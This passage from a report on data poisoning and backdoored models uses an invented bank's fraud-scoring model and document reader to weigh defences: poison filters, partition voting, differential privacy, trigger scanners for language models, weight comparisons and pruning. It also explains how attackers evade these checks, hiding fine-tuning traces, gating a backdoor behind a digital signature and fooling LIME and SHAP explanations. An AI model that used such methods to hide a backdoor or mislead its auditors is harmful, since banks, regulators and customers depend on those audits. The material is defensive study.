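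Spectral signatures did much worse on the mislabelled images here than in Tran and colleagues' tests on the same dataset. The method did better on correctly labelled poison, so correct labels don't always keep poison from being detected. The accuracy-based filter, a later method called inverse self-paced learning, did well in the first three experiments and less well in the last. A bank can't infer from one successful test that a filter will work on the next attack.

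The strongest-feature method was the most consistent, but it lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Its assumption also failed in one experiment with 5% poison. The models were trained on half of the dataset, which still contained enough triggers for them to learn the backdoor fully. One more example with the trigger therefore made no difference, and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which images they had poisoned.

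For a compliance model, the strongest feature may well be a real sign of laundering. But in the freight group, one more record changes the score by only about 0.0015, so this method would be unlikely to flag the false records.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

A defender can also leave the poison in the data and limit its effect. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes such methods as defences during training. One of them, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), provably limits the poison's effect. It divides the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote.

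A fixed formula calculates each record's part from its contents alone. An inserted or deleted record therefore affects one part, one model and at most one vote. If $n_1$ models vote for the winning answer and $n_2$ for the other, the result can't change unless someone inserts or deletes more than

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

records. The brackets mean rounding down, and $t$ is 0 if the winning answer also wins ties and 1 if it loses them.

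Suppose the invented bank trains 250 models, and 180 vote to raise an alert on a payment while 70 vote to let it pass. Switching 55 votes would produce a tie at 125. The alert therefore withstands 55 inserted or deleted records if ties go to "alert" and 54 if they go to "pass". A relabelled record counts as two changes because the formula may move it to a different part, so the guarantee covers only 27 relabelled records in either case.

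The guarantee also works in reverse. If the bank sees a vote of 180 to 70 and believes that nobody inserted more than 54 records, it can conclude that clean data would have led to the same decision. It doesn't need to find the poison or know what the trigger looks like. But the freight attack uses either 201 insertions or 31 relabelled records, and both exceed the guarantee's limits.

Levine and Feizi also offer a version for attacks that change only labels. Each model learns general features from all the records without their labels, then uses the labels from its own part, so relabelling a record can change only one vote. The table shows results for both versions on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network gets about 93% of images right. The fourth column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images could withstand, and the training times cover all the models combined.

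| Version | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed changes | Training time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General | 50 | 70.2% | 9 insertions or deletions | 75 minutes |
| General | 250 | 55.7% | 5 insertions or deletions | 145 minutes |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 relabelled images | 47 minutes |
| Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 relabelled images | 108 minutes |

The times for the labels-only version exclude the shared first stage. In the general version, going from 50 to 250 models weakened the guarantee, because each model trained on so few images that its vote was often wrong. Smaller models can reduce training time. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, trained 16 narrow networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. In one setting, however, classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

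The loss of accuracy would probably be worst on suspicious records, where the bank most needs the model. With 250 parts, each model gets 4,000 records, of which about 20 are suspicious. The freight group's 200 records average less than one per part, so hardly any model could learn about them. The vote might let freight payments pass even with clean data, and the guarantee would then apply to a wrong answer. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same objection more generally, noting that many useful features occur in only a few examples.

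A better design may not avoid this trade-off. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if an unproven conjecture holds, voting of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when the models learn from as little data as possible. Banks might benefit more from a variant that Wang and Feizi mention, in which each model learns from a different period, because someone who opened an account last month can't affect models trained on older records.

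### Differential privacy

Just as differential privacy can limit one bank's influence on a joint model, it can limit the influence of a single record if the bank adds random noise during training. The training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the share of poison.) Each further record can multiply the probability by the same factor, so for $k$ changed records

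$$\Pr[\text{outcome with poisoned data}]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{outcome with clean data}].$$

Suppose the outcome is a model that lets a particular payment pass, and that the noise produces such a model in 1% of training runs on clean data. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten poisoned records, the factor is $e^1$, or about 2.7, so the attacker can raise the chance to at most 2.7%.

With $\varepsilon=1$, the same ten records give a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The limit is far above 100%, so the attack could succeed every time without violating the guarantee. Even if clean data produced such a model only once in a million runs, the bound would allow a 2.2% chance with the poisoned data. The real effect of ten records may be much smaller, but the bank would need other evidence to show that.

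A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that private models may be less accurate. To keep the factor at 2.7 against the 201 false freight records, the bank would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.005. The same limit applies to genuine records, so the model could also learn very little from the 60 suspicious freight payments.

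## Finding a backdoor in a trained model

If the training data is gone, or the filters missed the poison, a bank has to look for the backdoor in the finished model. Its options depend on what it can access. If a vendor runs the invented bank's document reader on its own servers, the bank can only send it files and read the answers. If the vendor delivers the model's files, the bank can also examine the weights and activations. If the vendor built the reader by fine-tuning a public model, the bank can download the original and compare the two.

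Queries alone rarely reveal a trigger. The combination of payment type and account type in the earlier example occurs in four of every million records, so the bank's 200,000 validation records would contain it 0.8 times on average. If it did appear and was scored wrongly, it would look like one more miss among about a hundred. Some tests alter an input to see whether the score changes. The bank could take a live payment and repeatedly replace a few of its fields with values from known laundering records. A normal payment's score should rise, while a payment with a trigger should keep its low score until a replacement removes the trigger. But this works only after someone has used the trigger, and a legitimate payroll code might also keep the score low.

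*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) mentions audits of language models in which a second, trusted model questions the suspect one. Some tampered models state that someone has modified them when questioned in the right way.

### Working backwards from the output

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model $f$ assign nearly every image to that class:

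$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask $m$ marks which pixels of image $x$ to change, and $p$ gives their new values. The loss $L$ is low when the model assigns the patched images to class $t$, and the last term keeps the patch small. Normally it takes a large patch to make the model classify every image as a speed-limit sign. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor for that class, and the patch probably resembles the trigger.

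The equivalent for the invented bank is the smallest set of field values that brings nearly all known laundering records below 0.15. But the scoring model has only two outcomes, so the bank has no other classes to compare against. It would have to train several models on records it trusts to learn how small such a set normally is. Tree-based models also lack the gradients that guide the search, so the bank would have to try values one by one. Even then, it might find a legitimate feature that works like a trigger, as the tennis ball did in the work of Khaddaj and colleagues.

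The search is far larger for language models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that trigger reconstruction needs a list of the attacker's possible target outputs. But a model that reads documents can write endlessly many outputs. There are also too many possible triggers to try. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows more than $3\times10^{22}$ triggers of five tokens.

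Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the inspector already knows the bad behaviour and the trigger has a meaning, such as a date, instead of being an arbitrary string. Their methods reconstructed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

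### Classifiers trained on other models

An inspector can also train many clean models and many backdoored ones, then train a meta-classifier to tell them apart by their weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that this takes a large population of labelled models. The invented bank could train that many versions of its scoring model, since each takes little compute, but the meta-classifier would be trained only on the kinds of backdoor that the bank's staff thought of planting.

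A detector could also learn to flag any model that saw a rare value during training, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Such a model may differ from one that never saw the value, even if every label was correct. TrojAI, a benchmark for these detectors, therefore includes clean models whose training data contained the trigger with correct labels.

### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations while the model processes an input. A linear probe calculates

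$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations, and raises an alarm if $s(x)$ is above a chosen level. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples of two contrasting behaviours. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) with showing that simple probes accurately separate normal from malicious behaviour in the Sleeper Agents models. Petrowitsch and colleagues add that generic contrasts are enough to build such a probe, but the inspector still needs a hypothesis about what the model might do wrong.

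The probe can raise an alarm only while the model is processing a trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring live customer files than for inspecting a new model, unless the inspector already has prompts that activate the backdoor.

Finding where a model recognises its trigger may not be enough to stop the backdoor. *LLM Forensics: Where Do Backdoors Hide?* (Inria Paris, 2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some of the internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly did not control the switch, but disabling certain other features suppressed it.

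### The Trigger in the Haystack

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a backdoor scanner that needs a language model's files but doesn't need examples of the trigger or any further training. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Extraction.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
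2. **Candidates.** Software removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short pieces of text that occur in at least a third of that group, and joins overlapping pieces.
3. **Scoring.** The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Testing.** It keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

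The score in the third step combines three effects of a trigger. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the tokens of the question largely ignore them. The output also becomes more predictable. A model that is equally likely to choose any of eight next words has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that is certain of the next word has an entropy of 0. Finally, the answer that the model would have given without the trigger becomes unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of questions, the scanner calculates

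$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big],$$

with fixed weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$. Lower totals are more suspicious.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that repeated a fixed sentence after a trigger. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. For the five fixed-sentence models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step ranked it outside the top ten.

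The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore such inexact triggers.

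### What 13 clean models can show

Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 13 independent tests is $(1-f)^{13}$. This falls to 5% when

$$f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206.$$

At 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate could therefore be as high as about 21%. Bringing this limit below 1% would have required testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

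Suppose the invented bank scans 1,000 downloaded models, of which ten have backdoors. It would catch about nine of them. With a false-alarm rate of 21%, it would also flag about 204 clean models, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. The actual false-alarm rate may be much lower, and an analyst can check each alarm by testing the candidate trigger that comes with it.

The training conditions are a more serious limitation. About half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-sentence backdoor were poisoned. If a contractor poisoned 90 of the invented bank's 20,000 fine-tuning files, the model might memorise them much less strongly. The final step also needs a measure that suits the behaviour. For fixed sentences, the scanner checked whether answers to different questions became similar, and for code, it counted security flaws. The bank might count how many files the reader approves with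 and without each candidate. Microsoft, which developed the scanner, says it works best on fixed replies and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Two other studies tried only the extraction idea, with poor results. Petrowitsch and colleagues sampled 2,000 texts from each of six backdoored models and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often they appeared in these texts than in the original model's. No trigger ranked higher than 2,950th. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts had anything to do with that trigger. Neither study ran the full scanner, which was not designed to find backdoors that respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase, as several of these did.

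### Testing a list of possible triggers

Hughes and colleagues assume the inspector has the weights and knows which misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a trusted copy. They made about 800 backdoored versions of six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, give negative answers or disparage a particular person. The triggers included single words, phrases, related names and a style of writing.

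Of these, the false "safe" label is the most similar to a document reader's wrongful approval of a file. In five of the six models, the strongest backdoor of this type made the model label 70% to 100% of harmful requests as safe, but in Llama-3.1-8B the rate was only 15%.

To find the triggers, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. They conclude that this method recovers the trigger whenever the backdoor is effective.

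That conclusion is optimistic, because the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training. A real inspector would have to guess both the trigger and its position. Testing single tokens takes 3.6 million answers per model ($24{,}000\times150$), and a list of all two-token phrases would contain 576 million candidates. The experiment shows only that an inspector can often recognise a trigger that is already on his list.

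Three gradient-based search methods never found the trigger. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a five-token suffix and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a compliant answer more likely. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply without using the backdoor.

Jailbreaks also interfered with the look-up. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a quantity $\sigma_1$, which measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusing. For each candidate $c$ they calculated

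$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}.$$

Most planted triggers had a ratio of 0.80 or less, and most jailbreaks had a higher one. However, the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results, so the rule needs to be tested on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

Some backdoored models differed by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from clean copies fine-tuned on otherwise similar data. But the inspector in the researchers' scenario has no clean copy. A token search is also a poor way to find the backdoor that disparages a person, because any discussion of that person triggers it. In one model trained on various names for Joe Biden, mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. An inspector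 who tested politicians' names would probably have noticed.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the inspector has a trusted earlier version, he can look for what fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They planted five backdoors:

- repeating a fixed sentence after a trigger
- bringing up whales after a trigger
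- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- bringing up whales whenever the prompt concerned classical music
- criticising Elon Musk whenever the prompt concerned him

They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, once with an adapter and once by adjusting all the weights. For each of the six models, they also trained a version that concealed the backdoor on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 test cases.

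One method compares the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text, and another compares their activations. A third subtracts the old weights from the new ones and splits the difference into directions:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{new}}-W_{\text{old}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the activations match the pattern $v_i$, the fine-tuned layer adds an extra output in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The software takes the four strongest directions from each matrix and translates them into ranked lists of words. The best translation method, the J++-lens, estimates how the model's later layers will transform each direction. If the backdoor is about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

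With this translation, the weight comparison ranked a backdoor-related word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases, but attackers can evade the comparison. The table shows the rank of the best whale-related word, out of 72,558, for four versions of the whale backdoor with a fixed trigger.

| Version of the backdoor | Comparing outputs | Comparing activations | Comparing weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
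| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Training penalises whale words on ordinary prompts | 8,582 | 368 | 1 |
| Attacker reorders and rescales the hidden units | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Attacker trains only the matrices that read a layer's input | 1 | 1 | 261 |

The penalty removes the traces that the backdoor leaves on ordinary text. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change any answer, but it makes nearly every weight differ from the original. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, so Petrowitsch and colleagues advise auditors to use weights together with activations or outputs, though an attacker could presumably combine the evasions too.

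Hiding a backdoor can weaken it. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match the original model's outputs and activations on ordinary prompts. Backdoors for negative answers still succeeded about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which stopped working properly. The success rate of backdoors for harmful requests fell from about 39% to 9%.

A change that the comparison finds may also come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For the adapter version of the harmful-request backdoor, words connected with refusal ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Fine-tuning had changed refusals in both models, and the method detected that change. If the invented bank fine-tuned its document reader on trust files, words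 about trusts would probably rank high with or without a backdoor.

The score also depends on a target word that the researchers knew in advance, so it can be used to compare methods but not to detect backdoors. Between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, whereas 0.45% would be in the contractor's attack on the invented bank. At that share, the legitimate examples might account for all of the strongest directions.

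### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), with separate results for inspectors who can only query the model and for those who have full access to it.

The query-only result applies to any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but that anyone can check with a public key. In simplified form, the attacker replaces model $M$ with

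$$M'(x,s)=\begin{cases}\text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } x,\\ M(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At the invented bank, $x$ could be the main fields of a payment and $s$ a string in its reference field. The attacker can sign any payment he likes. An inspector without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, and without one he gets the same answers the original model would give. If he could read the model's code, he might notice the signature check, and the query-only result doesn't rule that out.

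The other result holds even when the inspector has the architecture, the weights and the training data, but only for certain algorithms that use random features. These algorithms calculate many randomly chosen functions of the input and then learn how to combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data but tampers with the random choices. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from one trained without tampering.

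The two results show that no detector can catch every possible backdoor, and that a customer who lets someone else train a model can't rely on inspection alone. Neither result implies that ordinary poisoned data produces an undetectable backdoor, and the theorem for full access doesn't extend to tree-based scoring models or fine-tuned language models. The attack on random features would fail if the bank made the random choices itself.

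Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what attackers can hide through poisoned labels. The proof treats the trigger as a rule $V$ that returns 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. If training on labelled examples installs this rule in a model, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training. The copy he obtains, $h$, satisfies

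$$\Pr[h(x)\ne V(x)]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1),$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggers the backdoor misses and $\varepsilon_0$ the share of ordinary inputs that activate it by mistake. If the backdoor misses 4% of triggers and wrongly responds to 1% of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong at most 4% of the time. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install in this way.

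Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the secret required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both remained at chance.

However, the defender needs a representative set of inputs already labeled as triggered or not. The invented bank might obtain one after an incident but probably wouldn't have one when it first inspects a model. Kaneko also states that the proof concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different problem from detecting a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights.

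### Removing a backdoor

A bank can try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues tested this on their models. For the harmful-request backdoors, removing half of the attention heads lowered the average success rate from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of the MLP layers, the other main component of these models, lowered it to 7%. But the pruned models scored only about three-quarters as high as before on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

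Pruning was less selective against backdoors for negative answers. Removing half of the components cut the success rate from 46% to about 26%, while the MMLU score fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. With 90% removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, although the models scored at chance level on MMLU.

Further fine-tuning gave mixed results in the earlier experiments with clean data and preference training. In *BackFlush*, Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) teach the suspect model unrelated material alongside clean examples, then make it unlearn that material. They found that this also disrupts existing backdoors, and report that attacks then succeed about 1% of the time, with clean accuracy of about 99%. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also aims to remove unknown backdoors, using internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

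The removal step in BackFlush doesn't need the trigger, but the method first has to decide whether a model is backdoored. It does so by testing how well the model already fits examples with a new, artificial trigger. The alarm condition is

$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau,$$

where the losses come from a clean model and the suspect one, and $\tau$ is a threshold. The idea is that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. Rachapudi and colleagues criticise other defences for requiring clean reference models, but their own detector requires one too.

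Adversarial training could remove the near misses that help the Haystack scanner, because it can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, as it did in Sleeper Agents. A bank should therefore probably scan a model before giving it this training.

To test whether removal worked, a bank needs inputs that activate the backdoor. Without the trigger, it would see normal answers both before and after the attempted removal. A bank that has recovered a working trigger could add it to 500 test files. If none of them produced the bad behaviour, the trigger's success rate on similar files would be at most about 0.6% at 95% confidence. The test would not check for a second backdoor with a different trigger.

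## How a poisoned model changes compliance decisions and why audits miss it

Suppose the checks described so far find nothing, and the invented bank starts using the scoring model poisoned by the 201 false freight records. A freight firm then sends a laundering payment. An unpoisoned model would have scored it 0.30, but this one scores it 0.1496, just below the alert threshold.

### From one low score to the next training set

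The payment raises no alert, so no analyst opens it and the bank doesn't report it to the authorities. At the end of the quarter, the bank labels the record "not suspicious", as it does for payments that an analyst has examined and found harmless, and it trains its next model on both.

The missed payment can also make the scores for the recipient's other payments too low. If one feature counts earlier alerts on the recipient's account, that count stays at zero. Outside information is unlikely to correct the record, because banks seldom learn the outcomes of cases they report, and the bank hasn't reported this one.

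The table shows the freight group over one year, assuming 100 new freight payments per quarter, 30 of them laundering, and a bank that keeps all its old records. None of the new payments raises an alert, so each quarter all 100 enter the training data as "not suspicious".

| Quarters after the attack | Group's score | Score if the bank now deletes the 201 false records | Score if every label were correct |
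|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.1496 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The score halves in a year even without further poisoning. Deleting the false records brings the alerts back only if the bank does it within two quarters. After that, the payments the model failed to flag are enough to keep the score below the threshold, so analysts would also have to re-examine old freight payments.

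If the bank marked unreviewed payments as such and left them out of training, it would lose nearly all its examples of normal payments, because the poisoned model raises alerts on only 4,860 of the 200,000 validation records, or 2.4%.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a long-standing version in medicine. If doctors order the definitive test only for certain patients, estimates of how well they diagnose a disease can be biased. Revelas and Boldea (2025) raise the same concern about insurers in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, because insurers can establish fraud with high certainty only in the claims they investigate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that if a lender retrains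 its model only on the applicants it accepted, the model can end up arbitrarily far from the one that complete data would have produced.

The hypothetical bank makes the problem worse by filling in missing labels with "not suspicious", which pushes all the errors in the same direction. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can choose which group it affects.

### Which errors come to light

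With a credit model, different errors stay hidden. If the invented bank lends to someone who can't repay, it finds out when the payments stop, but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid.

| Error | Who may notice | Does the bank learn the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Laundering payment scored too low | Usually nobody at the bank | Rarely |
| Harmless payment scored too high | The analyst who opens the alert | Usually, within days or weeks |
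| Bad loan approved | The bank, when the borrower stops paying | Usually, after some months |
| Good loan refused | The applicant | Almost never |

Someone who poisons a credit model to get loans he won't repay has limited time, because each default becomes a correct label at the next retraining. Insurance premiums that are too low have the same problem, since claims eventually reveal the mistake. The attack by Kühlem and colleagues on health-insurance models would have produced such premiums.

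Wrongful refusals can last much longer. Suppose somebody with a grudge poisons the credit model against applicants from one district. The bank stops lending there, so it gets no new examples of repaid loans that could raise the district's scores again. Applicants know the bank refused them and can complain, but each refusal looks ordinary on its own, and an applicant can't see how the bank treated his neighbours.

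### A plausible but false case summary

The document reader can mislead an analyst who does look at the case. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes the first decision about an alert as weighing evidence and explanations, which analysts have to do quickly and for many alerts. A good summary saves them a lot of reading.

Suppose a trust's file has 80 pages, and the deed names a beneficiary who is on a sanctions list. A poisoned model could write a half-page summary that describes the trust correctly but leaves out this person and recommends approval. Every statement in the summary might be true, so checking each one against the page it cites would not reveal the omission. The analyst would have to read the deed to notice it.

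The summary can also influence later decisions. The bank keeps it in the file, next year's reviewer starts from it, and the lending department may rely on it if the trust asks for a loan. If the bank fine-tunes the reader on approved files, the new version can learn to leave out the same kind of fact.

Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' justifications tend not to match how they reached their answers. *When Backdoors Speak* (2024) found that when a backdoored model explained its answers to poisoned inputs, it attended more to the words it had just written and less to the input than it did with clean inputs. Someone with access to the model's internals might be able to monitor this difference, but an analyst who sees only the finished text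 could not.

### What reviewers see and what they don't

Human review works well against errors that produce alerts. If a poisoned model starts flagging payrolls, analysts find nothing wrong and close the alerts, and their decisions become correct labels. *TRACK* (2026), which presents a detector that ranks accounts for review, recommends additional review based on rules and investigators' judgement. A hand-written rule could send some payments straight to an analyst whatever their score, and poisoned training data couldn't change it.

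However, analysts at the invented bank see only the 2.4% of records that raise alerts. The other 195,140 validation records include the 12 suspicious freight payments. If analysts reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged records, they would have about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the 12. For a 95% chance, they would have to review about 43,000, nearly nine times the number of alerts.

A random sample is still useful because its labels don't depend on the model. Revelas and Boldea mention an earlier method for correcting selection bias that used a dataset in which investigators had examined some claims at random. But checking random payments leaves investigators less time for those more likely to be fraudulent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes the general trade-off between checking the most promising cases and checking others to learn something new.

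Reviewers can also have trouble using what they do see. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical credit officer who receives SHAP values for 20 features, doesn't understand them and ignores the model. An analyst with a long queue might instead accept whatever the model recommends.

### Random tests rarely contain the trigger

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) explains that an audit weighs evidence for a stated claim. Tests can support the claim that a model catches at least 85% of suspicious payments, if the labels are right, but the claim that a model has no backdoor is much harder to support. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system whose workings are hidden, unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

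Suppose that one record in a million contains the trigger, and an auditor tests 50,000 records chosen at random. The chance that none of them contains it is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{50{,}000}\approx e^{-0.05}\approx 0.951.$$

The auditor therefore misses the trigger about 95% of the time. He would need to test about 3 million records for a 95% chance of including one with the trigger. That record would probably be harmless, so a low score would be correct. If only 0.5% of the records with the trigger are suspicious, as in the bank's data overall, he would need to test about 600 million records for the same chance of including a suspicious one with the trigger.

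Systematic tests can do better. If a model has 20 features with five possible values each, an auditor could add each of the 142,500 possible three-value triggers to a few known laundering records and see which ones lower the score. This is feasible if the model scores records quickly. But with 100 possible values per feature, there are 1.14 billion possible triggers, and the auditor doesn't know that the trigger consists of three values.

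### Test labels can be missing or poisoned

The catch rates given so far for the invented bank assume that all 200,000 validation records are labelled correctly. If the labels come only from the poisoned model's own alerts, the bank knows of 888 suspicious payments. The model caught all of them, so its measured catch rate is 100%. Its true rate is 88.8%, because it missed another 112 suspicious payments, which the bank never labelled as suspicious.

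The bank is therefore most likely to find the freight attack in the first validation after the poisoning. The previous model was still raising alerts on freight firms when the bank collected the records for that validation, so the 12 suspicious payments have correct labels if the analysts reviewed them properly. After another quarter or two, the only freight payments in the validation set are ones that the poisoned model let through.

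Good results against such labels can be misleading. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated company data, and one task was to find couriers who stole orders. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used the earlier decisions of the company's risk software as labels, as its instructions recommended. It built several models and reached 0.932 on a ranking measure with a maximum of 1. Those decisions were reliable in only one direction, so the score mostly measured agreement with the old software. The agent did describe the labels as proxies in its notes.

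The test data can also contain poisoned records. Suppose a database engineer plants 200 backdoored laundering records labelled "not suspicious", and the bank then sets aside a random fifth of its records for testing. About 40 of the planted records end up in the test set. The backdoored model lets all 40 pass, and the test counts them as correct. A clean model would flag most of them, and the test would count those flags as errors, so the bank would prefer the backdoored model.

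Testing on later records avoids this if the poisoning has stopped. It doesn't help if a dishonest analyst is still closing alerts, or if a data vendor's altered ownership record affects old and new payments alike.

### Explanations can point to the wrong cause

An auditor might ask why the model gave a particular payment a low score. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models, as close to the default choice for one common type of fraud model. TreeSHAP gives regulators a consistent account of why a model flagged a transaction. But people usually request explanations only for flagged payments, so the bank probably has none for the payments the model missed.

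Someone who controls the model can also manipulate its explanations. The usual form of SHAP and a related method, LIME, make many altered copies of a record and observe how the model's output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that these copies often look quite unlike real records. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and built a model of the form

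$$e(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record},\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

Here $f$ makes the real decisions, and $\psi$ is a harmless model that handles the explanation software's queries. In a test on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, $f$ used only gender, while $\psi$ used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked this harmless feature as the most important for 91% of the test applicants. A version built to fool SHAP moved gender out of first place for 85%.

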